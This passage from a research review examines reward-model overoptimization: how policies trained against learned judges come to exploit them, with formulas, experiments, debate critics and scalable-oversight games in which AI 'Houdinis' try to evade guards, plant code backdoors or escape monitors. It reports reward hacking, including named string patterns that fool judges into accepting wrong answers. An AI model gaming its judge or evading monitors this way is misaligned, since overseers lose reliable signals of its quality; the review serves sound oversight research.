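A larger pool can still miss rarer defects. If a defect affects 1 output in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of containing no affected outputs, yet best-of-100,000 would select one 63 percent of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

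## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed judge

The answer pools in the previous section came from fixed policies. During training, the policy changes at every step while the judge usually stays fixed. In some experiments of this kind, true quality rises along with the score and later falls. In others, the score rises from the start but true quality never improves.

### The curves from 2022

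The rise and fall is the older finding. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and the kind of prompts OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold judge picked the better one in each. The researchers trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each judge, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

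Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and G the gain in average gold score. The formulas they settled on were

$$G_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the judge and the method. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain there is b times d.

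In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every judge size, while b fell smoothly as the judges got larger. Because b appears in the exponent, a modest drop in b moves the peak a long way. For example, if a is 1, lowering b from 1/3 to 1/4 moves the peak from 55 nats to 403 and raises the gain in gold score there from 2.5 to 5.0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The form of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate judge, and measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's outputs. On these results, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a parabola in KL, but about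 the same error as the best-of-N formula, which is a parabola in d.

The curves are smooth only as averages over many prompts. On one riddle whose usual answer is a sponge, best-of-10 chose the sponge, and best-of-100 chose a wrong answer with a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 chose another answer, which the gold judge scored slightly above the sponge.

More training data also made the judges harder to exploit, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the 2022 work gives no explicit formula for this. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't.

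Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter judge, so the policies were 100 and 500 times its size. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The judge also overrated the two policies by almost the same amount. This counts against the idea that a larger capability gap makes exploitation worse, although two policy sizes are too few to rule out a threshold.

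Two further results concern defences. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early: the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. They also used the formula to predict the benefit of retraining the judge. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a fresh judge, raises the final gold score by

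$$b\,d\,\log k.$$

Three rounds would add 1.1bd, and a fourth would add only 0.3bd more. This loosely fits later retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which most methods improved little after the third round.

### Why the gold score fell

Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to light-tailed error that depends on quality, but they didn't measure OpenAI's judges and couldn't rule out heavy-tailed error. The 2022 results give some evidence about the tails of those judges' scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of N lies on average about 1.3d standard deviations above the mean, for any N from 2 to 60,000. If they are exponentially distributed, the best score grows roughly in proportion to log N, and so to d². Heavier tails make it grow even faster. So a plot of the average judge score against d should be nearly straight for normal scores and bend upwards for exponential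 or heavier tails. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-N it bent slightly downwards. The scores therefore seem to have had light tails, at least over the range they sampled, which makes heavy-tailed error an unlikely cause of the fall.

This relation also helps interpret the best-of-N formula, in which the gold score is d(a − bd). Since the average judge score is roughly proportional to d, average quality is roughly a parabola in the judge's score. If the error were normal and independent of quality, the relationship would be linear and b would be zero. A positive b therefore suggests that error depends on quality.

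Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal failure, in which optimization moves outputs beyond the judge's training data. But the judges were trained on answers from a policy like the one that best-of-N sampled from. The fall in gold score under best-of-N must therefore have come from answers that were rare for that policy, not from new kinds of answer. The curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning were similar when gold score was plotted against judge score instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Gold score can therefore fall without drift into new kinds of output, though such drift may worsen the fall.

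### Rising acceptance at constant accuracy

The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Zhou trained on its own verdicts shows the other pattern. In each of two rounds, the model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 problems. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. On 1,319 test problems, the model's accuracy went from 21 to 20 percent, while the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65 to 91 percent.

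Since the judge and the policy were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient. To check this, Zhou had the original model judge answers to 128 of the test problems. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65 to 89 percent, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. As a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's acceptance rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about 3 percentage points.

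The judge's average error can't grow without limit. If p is the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of right answers it rejects, the average of X is

$$E[X] = (1-p)\,f - p\,m \;\le\; 1-p.$$

When the model's accuracy was 21 percent, the limit was 0.79 and the average error after training was 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 84 percent. The limit was lower, at 0.16, because the judge had fewer wrong answers to accept, and the average error after training was 0.09.

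Zhou treats this as a prediction by using the policy's accuracy from before training, which works only if training doesn't lower that accuracy. In one pairing that Wang tested, the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 percent, while the judge ended up accepting nearly everything it produced. The average error was then about 0.98, compared with the 0.67 predicted from its starting accuracy.

Training against one judge also produced wrong answers that other judges accepted. The table shows how acceptance of wrong answers changed in one of Zhou's three runs.

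| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Small Qwen3, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

A policy can still learn to exploit a panel that accepts an answer only if all three judges do. When Zhou used such a panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent. Rewarding answers that satisfy three judges at once seems to favour errors that convince judges in general.

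The outcome also varied by chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, acceptance rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two, while accuracy barely changed in all five. In the main experiments, the policy had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

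### Making the judge answer first

A small change to the judging procedure eliminated most of these false positives. When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain, it still accepted 72 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could see the policy's solution throughout.

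If the judge's solution doesn't depend on the policy's, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate then can't exceed the judge's own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. This judge solved 93 percent of problems on its own, so the limit was about 7 percent. The actual rate was 72 percent, which suggests that the policy's answer had influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

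Zhou also trained a policy on a stricter version of this reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. In the main experiment, the judge and policy had the same weights, but the judge solved 93 percent of the problems itself, while the policy solved about 20 percent in its restricted format. If the policy is the better solver, its right answers get no reward on problems that the judge gets wrong.

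A test on programming problems shows this limit. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou used hidden unit tests to determine which worked. When the same model chose among them, the average error of the chosen programs was 0.59. Having it commit to its own solution before judging raised the error to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same change reduced the average error from 0.38 to 0.23.

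### A weaker judge with a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could help the weaker judge in their Gemini experiment. In their version of debate, the policy writes a solution, and the same model, prompted differently, writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both before voting. If a share r of the votes favours the solution, the solution receives a reward of r and the critique receives 1 − r, so the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong.

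Without the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, while with it, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without the critic. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones fell steadily without the critic but persisted much longer with it.

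The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so some of the delay in exploitation may come from slower training. A run without the critic at the same slower pace would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

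The size of the two-point gain is also uncertain. The researchers compared three runs without the critic to four debate runs, which had different word limits and prompts. They acknowledge that their 99.9 percent probability that debate peaks higher is overconfident, because they counted several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. Adding the critic helped, but the weakened judge's verdicts were still much less reliable than the stronger judge's with a critic. Letting the policy reply to the critique raised accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique.

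Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think players trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, critics often invented flaws even within the limit.

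Some attempts to make judging easier failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

Exploits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the reward came from the answer key, it was much higher on training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with this, since false positives spread most when the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem.

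### Judge quality or the capability gap

Weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap between judge and policy, so the results from Kenton and colleagues can't show which of the two matters. Wang tried to separate them by training two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in twelve combinations. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each read a grade-school problem and a solution, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

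To measure how deeply a policy exploited a judge, Wang set a score threshold that 80 percent of the policy's right answers passed before training. If $f_0$ is the starting share of wrong answers above that threshold and f the share later in training, the depth of exploitation is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

The depth is 0 if f has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. When the smaller policy was trained against the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge, f rose from 0.16 to 0.47, which gives a depth of 0.37.

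Judges with a higher AUC before training were exploited less deeply by the end. Over the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and final depth was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the capability gap and final depth was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34).

Wang had also planned two comparisons in advance. In both, the policy exploited the judge sooner when the gap was larger, meaning that the judge was further ahead of the policy. If the gap determined the speed of exploitation, exploitation should have taken at least as long with the larger gap.

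| Comparison | Policy | Qwen judge | Gap | Judge AUC | Steps until h reaches 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

These results contradict a simple version of the gap account, but they don't establish the alternative. For any one policy, the gap and the AUC rank the judges in the same order, because the gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the gap from the AUC. The interval for the difference between the two correlations with depth reaches zero, and it is too narrow because the pairings share policies and judges.

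AUC doesn't fully explain the depth of exploitation either. With the larger policy, a Llama judge and a small Qwen3 judge both had an AUC of about 0.70, but the final depths were 0.80 and 0.98. Depth also varied widely among judges of about the same size. For the smaller policy, it was 0.37 with a 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 with an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 with a 7B OLMo judge.

The small Qwen3 judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, was the only one smaller than its policy. It solved about 59 percent of the problems, and the policy solved 61 percent. The policy exploited both this judge and a judge of its own size almost completely, and it exploited the smaller one no sooner. Because the small judge and its policy were about equally skilled, the experiment provides little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges, which is the case that matters for overseeing stronger models.

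### Larger judges and more accurate ones

If the judge's own quality is what matters, a larger judge should keep helping even after it is larger than the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. They used comparisons labelled by the gold judge to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A policy then repeatedly wrote two stories for the same prompt and was trained to make the story that a smaller judge preferred more likely.

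Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger judges produced better policies. The researchers converted the gold judge's comparisons into Elo ratings. A four-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1488 with a four-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an eight-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Among judges that reasoned first, the eight-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the largest, at 1507 against 1451.

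Higher accuracy on a fixed test set didn't make a judge better for training. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge about human-written stories, but the policies trained against them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier version of one reasoning judge also worked better than a later version, although it agreed with the gold judge less often (79 percent of the time versus 82 percent). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang's result, because Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers before training, while Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on human-written stories.

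One result favours the gap account. When policies were trained against a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest peaked near the end of training, at around step 460. A four-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and an eight-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The larger policies may have exploited the judge sooner or just learned faster per step. Policies trained against judges that gave only a verdict did not show this pattern.

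The evidence comparing the two kinds of judge is weaker than the evidence on size. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen model compared stories from the best policies, it preferred stories from the policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. High gold ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one run, 94 percent of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

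### Why quality sometimes never rises

The two patterns arose partly because some policies had little room to improve. The next table compares training on the answer key with training on a judge. For Wang's policies, the judge column gives the best result reached at any point in training with any judge.

| Policy | Gain from the answer key | Largest gain from a judge | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end, with a judge |
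|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, Gemini | over 10 points | about 6 points | just under 67% | below its 73% peak |
| Wang, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 points | 4 points | 61% | 43% to 61% |
| Wang, 0.5 billion parameters | 2 points | 3 points | 33% | 2% to 33% |
| Zhou, 4 billion parameters | 3 points | none | 21% | 20% |

The gains of 2 to 4 points in Wang's rows are small enough to be due to chance. Only the Gemini policy improved a lot when trained with the answer key, and it was also the only one that clearly improved when trained with a judge. The other policies had little to learn from these training runs, so the main effect of training them against a judge was exploitation.

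The way researchers measure accuracy can also determine which pattern they see. Wang compared random samples from the policy with the answers it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. After 50 steps against the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points on random samples but only 3.5 points on its most likely answers, a gain that could be due to chance. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answers more often. In most pairings, accuracy on random samples rose and then fell, while accuracy on the most likely answers stayed flat or fell.

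Under the tail models, quality rises at first whenever the judge ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one more often than not. After that, quality keeps rising if the judge's error is independent and normal, and returns to its starting level if the error is independent and heavy-tailed. If wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones, quality falls and can end up below its starting level. The curves from Gao and colleagues fit this last case best, given the light tails of their judges' scores.

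If all problems are alike, none of these models predicts Zhou's flat accuracy. Before training, that judge accepted 96 percent of right answers and 65 percent of wrong ones, so keeping only accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21 to 28 percent. But problems differ, and if every answer to a hard problem is wrong, no judge can select a right one. In the programming test, the small judge accepted about 88 percent of working programs and 45 percent of faulty ones. If all problems were alike, choosing among accepted programs would have raised the success rate from about 30 to 46 percent, but best-of-16 raised it only from 27 to 29 percent. A judge can score well across a whole test set because it distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same problem.

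The later fall in accuracy in the Gemini run is harder to attribute to the tail of the starting distribution, because by then nearly all of the policy's solutions contained the novel impersonating passages described earlier. Measuring the judge's errors on the starting policy's answers would probably not have predicted it. Selection among those answers alone could still, in principle, lower accuracy after an initial rise, since a judge can give its highest average votes to wrong answers.

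## Whether the argument implies a sharp capability threshold

According to step 6 of the argument, exploitation of the judge's errors becomes unavoidable past some capability gap between policy and judge. That sentence contains four claims:

1. Enough search against a judge lowers true quality.
2. The decline is abrupt.
3. It starts at the same policy–judge gap on every task.
4. Past that gap, no training method avoids it.

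None of them implies the next, and even the claim about search holds only for some judges. Gui and colleagues proved that more search never hurts if the judge's error is normal and independent of quality. Quality does eventually fall if the judge's errors vary more on worse answers, or if independent error is heavy-tailed and quality has a ceiling. But this may take more search than any developer will do. For example, a defect that affects only the top 1 in 100,000 scores can lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at N = 1,000.

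### How abrupt the decline can be

For a fixed policy and judge, there is a limit on how fast best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows. In the worst case, every output below some rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, is right and every output above it is wrong. Best-of-N then gives a right answer only if all N samples fall below u, which has probability $x = u^N$. With 2N samples the probability is x², so doubling N lowers accuracy by x − x², which is largest at x = ½, where it equals ¼. No other relationship between rank and accuracy gives a larger drop, because going from N to 2N only moves the selected output's probability from ranks below the one where $u^N = ½$ to ranks above it. Doubling the number of samples therefore never lowers accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, while a tenfold increase can lower it by up to 70.

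Score distributions with normal tails give a much gentler decline. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25, and the developer draws N answers of each kind. In the approximation that Yano and colleagues use, the highest score in each group varies by about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log N}$ around the typical value given earlier, $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. If the variation is treated as equally large in both groups, the chance that the best right answer outscores the best wrong one is

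$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\sqrt{2\log N}}{\sigma_w}\left(\Delta\mu - \Delta\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}\right),$$

where Δμ is 1, Δσ is 0.25 and $\sigma_w$ is 1.25. The next table compares this leading-order formula with a direct numerical calculation.

| Answers of each kind, N | Leading-order chance | Numerical result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
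| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The formula crosses one half at N*, which is about 3,000 here, and the numerical result crosses it at just over 20,000. Nothing special happens at either value. In the numerical result, each tenfold increase in search lowers the figure by 7 to 14 points, so a developer who went from 100 samples to 200 would see a drop of a point or two, which could easily go undetected in a test of a few hundred questions.

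A bigger difference in spread makes the decline steeper, but it also makes it start at a much smaller N.

### From search to capability

These formulas depend on the amount of search and two score distributions, but they have no variable for the skill of the policy or the judge. They therefore can't imply a capability threshold without a further rule that links skill to search or to the distributions. At least four candidate rules exist, and they lead to different predictions.

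The simplest link between capability and N is that a more capable policy acts like a larger N. It may train for longer, or try out and discard many drafts in its reasoning. If each generation of models multiplies the effective N by ten, the chance of success in the example falls from 0.72 to 0.28 over four generations. If each generation multiplies N by ten thousand instead, the same fall takes a single generation, and a developer who tested the judge once per generation would see it work and then fail. The decline would look sudden even though the tails contain no abrupt change. The slope of the chance of success against capability is its slope against log N multiplied by how fast log N grows with capability, so a decline that is gradual in log N can be steep in capability if log N grows fast enough.

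Even with this link, the decline wouldn't come at a fixed level of capability, because N* depends on the ratio Δμ/Δσ, which varies by judge and task. If effective N grows tenfold per generation, starting from 1, the policy reaches N* after about 0.9 generations when the ratio is 2, 3.5 generations when it is 4, and 22 generations when it is 10. The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues also provide some evidence against the link itself, since a policy five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

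But a more capable policy is also right more often, which can make a judge safer to optimize against on a fixed set of problems. Suppose 1 in 1,000 wrong answers fools the judge completely. A policy that is right 20 percent of the time produces such an answer about once in 1,250 outputs. A policy that is right 95 percent of the time produces one in 20,000, so finding one takes 16 times as much search. Zhou also showed that the judge's average error can't exceed the policy's share of wrong answers.

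A more capable policy may also produce kinds of output that a weaker one never would. Extremal Goodhart depends on such outputs, because the judge's errors on ordinary answers are a poor guide to its errors on new kinds. They are also the most plausible source of a sharp threshold, since a policy may be unable to carry out some strategy at all until it reaches a certain level of skill. The tail models don't predict that level because they take the distribution of outputs as given.

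Finally, a capable policy might work out what the judge rewards and write accordingly, which is adversarial failure in Garrabrant's terms. Its answers needn't be rare, strange or far from the judge's training data. The policy might also find an exploit on the first attempt, so the number of samples would stop being a useful measure of optimization pressure. There could be a capability threshold for this behavior, but it wouldn't follow from steps 1 to 5, because they are about selection among extremes.

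### Evidence for abrupt shifts

The best-known evidence for thresholds comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on these functions and measured the reward they had intended. Depending on the simulation, the largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

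In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The goal was short commutes, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because some passengers never arrived. In the COVID simulation, the reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but was politically damaging.

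Higher capability lowered the intended reward for five of the nine functions. For four of these, three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation, the drop was sharp and came with a change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions and argue that extrapolating from smaller models would have missed them. In most cases the flawed reward and the intended one were still positively correlated, even in the trained agents. When they gave the traffic agent finer control instead of a larger network, the flawed reward stayed about the same while the intended one fell, so the training score did not show the drop either. They also tested automatic detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

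The result shows that increasing capability can produce a jump, and it is the strongest evidence for one. It doesn't show that the jump depends on a capability gap between policy and judge, because the rewards were fixed formulas with no capability of their own and only the agent's capability varied. Five of the nine reward functions produced no sharp transition, including a glucose-control reward that did cause harm. Because the researchers constructed the flaws, four in nine is not an estimate of how often jumps occur elsewhere.

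Later experiments with learned judges offer less support. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and saw no jump. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner against one reasoning judge, but not against judges that gave only a verdict.

We still have good reason to expect some abruptness with learned judges, because many of their flaws are discrete. A judge either accepts a certain meaningless string as a correct answer or doesn't, and a policy either produces that string or doesn't. Under best-of-N, the chance that the samples include a rare exploit rises from 25 to 75 percent as N increases about fivefold, which is much faster than the decline in the table.

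Reinforcement learning can be faster still because each reward makes the exploit more common, which brings more rewards. Suppose an exploit starts in 1 output in 1,000 and its odds double every 10 training steps. It appears in about 3 percent of outputs at step 50, 50 percent at step 100 and 97 percent at step 150. A developer who read a few dozen outputs at step 50 might not see it at all. Constant growth in the odds is enough to cause this rise, without any threshold in the policy's skill.

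### Predicting which flaw training will find

If exploits grow this way, the one that takes over should be predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* in November 2026. They studied 14 patterns that judges sometimes accept as correct answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Each judge saw the reference answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it.

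The prediction uses two rates measured before training: how often the policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying these rates by the number of outputs per training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded outputs with that pattern per step at the start of training. Each step had 256 outputs, so a pattern that makes up 2 percent of outputs and passes 69 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3.5.

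The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore mixed the patterns into its fine-tuning data, at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent each, and varied which patterns got which percentage. They then did 36 main reinforcement learning runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward.

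The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That first pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers used just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either accepted less often by the judge or produced less often by the policy. The policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first in all six, and began within the range of steps the researchers had recorded in advance.

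Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, by which point the exploited patterns had produced between 234 and 804 rewarded outputs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs, but this cut-off probably reflects the length of training rather than a threshold. At an exposure of 1.92, a pattern produces about 580 rewarded outputs in 300 steps even if it doesn't become more common, which is within the range observed when exploitation began. In a run ten times as long, the cut-off might be ten times lower. The unmodified policy's exposure was below 0.03. At that rate, producing 234 rewarded outputs would take nearly 8,000 steps unless the pattern became more common first.

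Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In three of the two-pattern runs, a second pattern with an exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 later replaced the first. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, and once the first exploit filled most outputs, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still become more common.

These results are evidence against the idea that exploitation begins at a fixed capability gap between policy and judge. A judge with half a billion parameters, a third of the policy's size, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and the policy never exploited it in six runs. A judge with seven billion parameters accepted two of the patterns 69 and 86 percent of the time, and the policy exploited it in both two-pattern runs that used it. Higher general accuracy didn't prevent exploitation either. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate was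 exploited in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate in only one of three.

However, the policy's accuracy affected whether it exploited the judge. Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, which the original policy solved about 17 percent of the time, and an easy set, which it solved about 76 percent of the time. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. The training algorithm scores each answer relative to seven others for the same problem. An exploit's standardized reward is about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer of the eight, but about 0.5 if six are accepted. Exploits therefore earn less reward when the policy can solve more of the problems, at least until its developers move on to harder ones.

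The method ranks only the flaws on a list that the researchers chose, and they also raised the frequency of those flaws. It can't assign an exposure to a kind of output that nobody has thought of, and a jump like the one in the traffic simulation would come from that kind of output.

### Oversight as a smooth function of a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, without training a policy against a judge. They set language models against each other in four games, in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer among the players. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden malicious function in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

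From the results, they gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Houdini rated 400 points higher than the Guard wins ten games for each one it loses. The Guard's chance of winning falls from 75 to 25 percent as the Houdini gains about 380 points on it, so in this model oversight becomes steadily less reliable as the gap grows, without a sharp threshold.

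This smoothness is partly an assumption. The Elo formula is a smooth curve whatever the data, and the researchers fitted straight lines, with optional flat stretches at either end, to the relationship between general ability and game ratings. A sudden change would appear as a poor fit rather than as a threshold. The models also followed instructions to deceive and had not been trained against the particular Guard they faced. The study is therefore better evidence that a gradual model can summarize these games than that no jump exists.

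What the games do show is that the size of the gap isn't enough to predict the result. Suppose a Guard has general ability g, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and the Houdini has ability g + Δ. If game ratings rise with general ability at rates $m_G$ for Guards and $m_H$ for Houdinis, then

$$E_G - E_H = \text{constant} + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H\,\Delta.$$

The result depends on the gap Δ alone only if the two rates are equal, and in the four games they weren't. Guards gained more from general ability in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code. For example, if $m_G$ is 1, $m_H$ is ½, the constant is 0 and the gap is 400 points, the Guard wins 24 percent of the time when g is 0 and 50 percent when g is 400.

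In Debate and Wargames, a Houdini's rating hardly rose with its general ability. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the Guard's ability, rather than on the gap between the two. This resembles the judge account that Wang contrasts with the gap account. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked; their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

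The same gap in general ability can lead to different success rates in different games. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 9.4 percent in Wargames, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code, 13.5 percent in Mafia and 51.7 percent in Debate, where guessing would succeed about 50 percent of the time. These estimates already assume the best available chain of intermediate overseers.

### Whether a single gap can be measured

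A fixed threshold also requires one agreed measure of the gap, which is hardest to get for the tasks that most need a learned judge. One such task is deciding which AI safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of research proposals, and a judge has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced safety researcher preferred. Other experienced researchers have an estimated accuracy of 77 percent, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60 percent.

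With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Fable 5 scored barely outside that range, and the other models Baig and colleagues tested scored inside it, although several were among the strongest available. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of how good a judge is at this task, so a gap in general ability would be the wrong number to compare with a threshold.

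True quality is uncertain here as well, because nobody ran the proposed studies to see which were worthwhile. The benchmark instead measures agreement with people. At first the researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed their disagreements and kept only judgments they felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in scores helped raise it to the final 77 percent. The benchmark therefore leaves out close calls, and measuring a policy's skill at writing proposals would run into the same disagreements.

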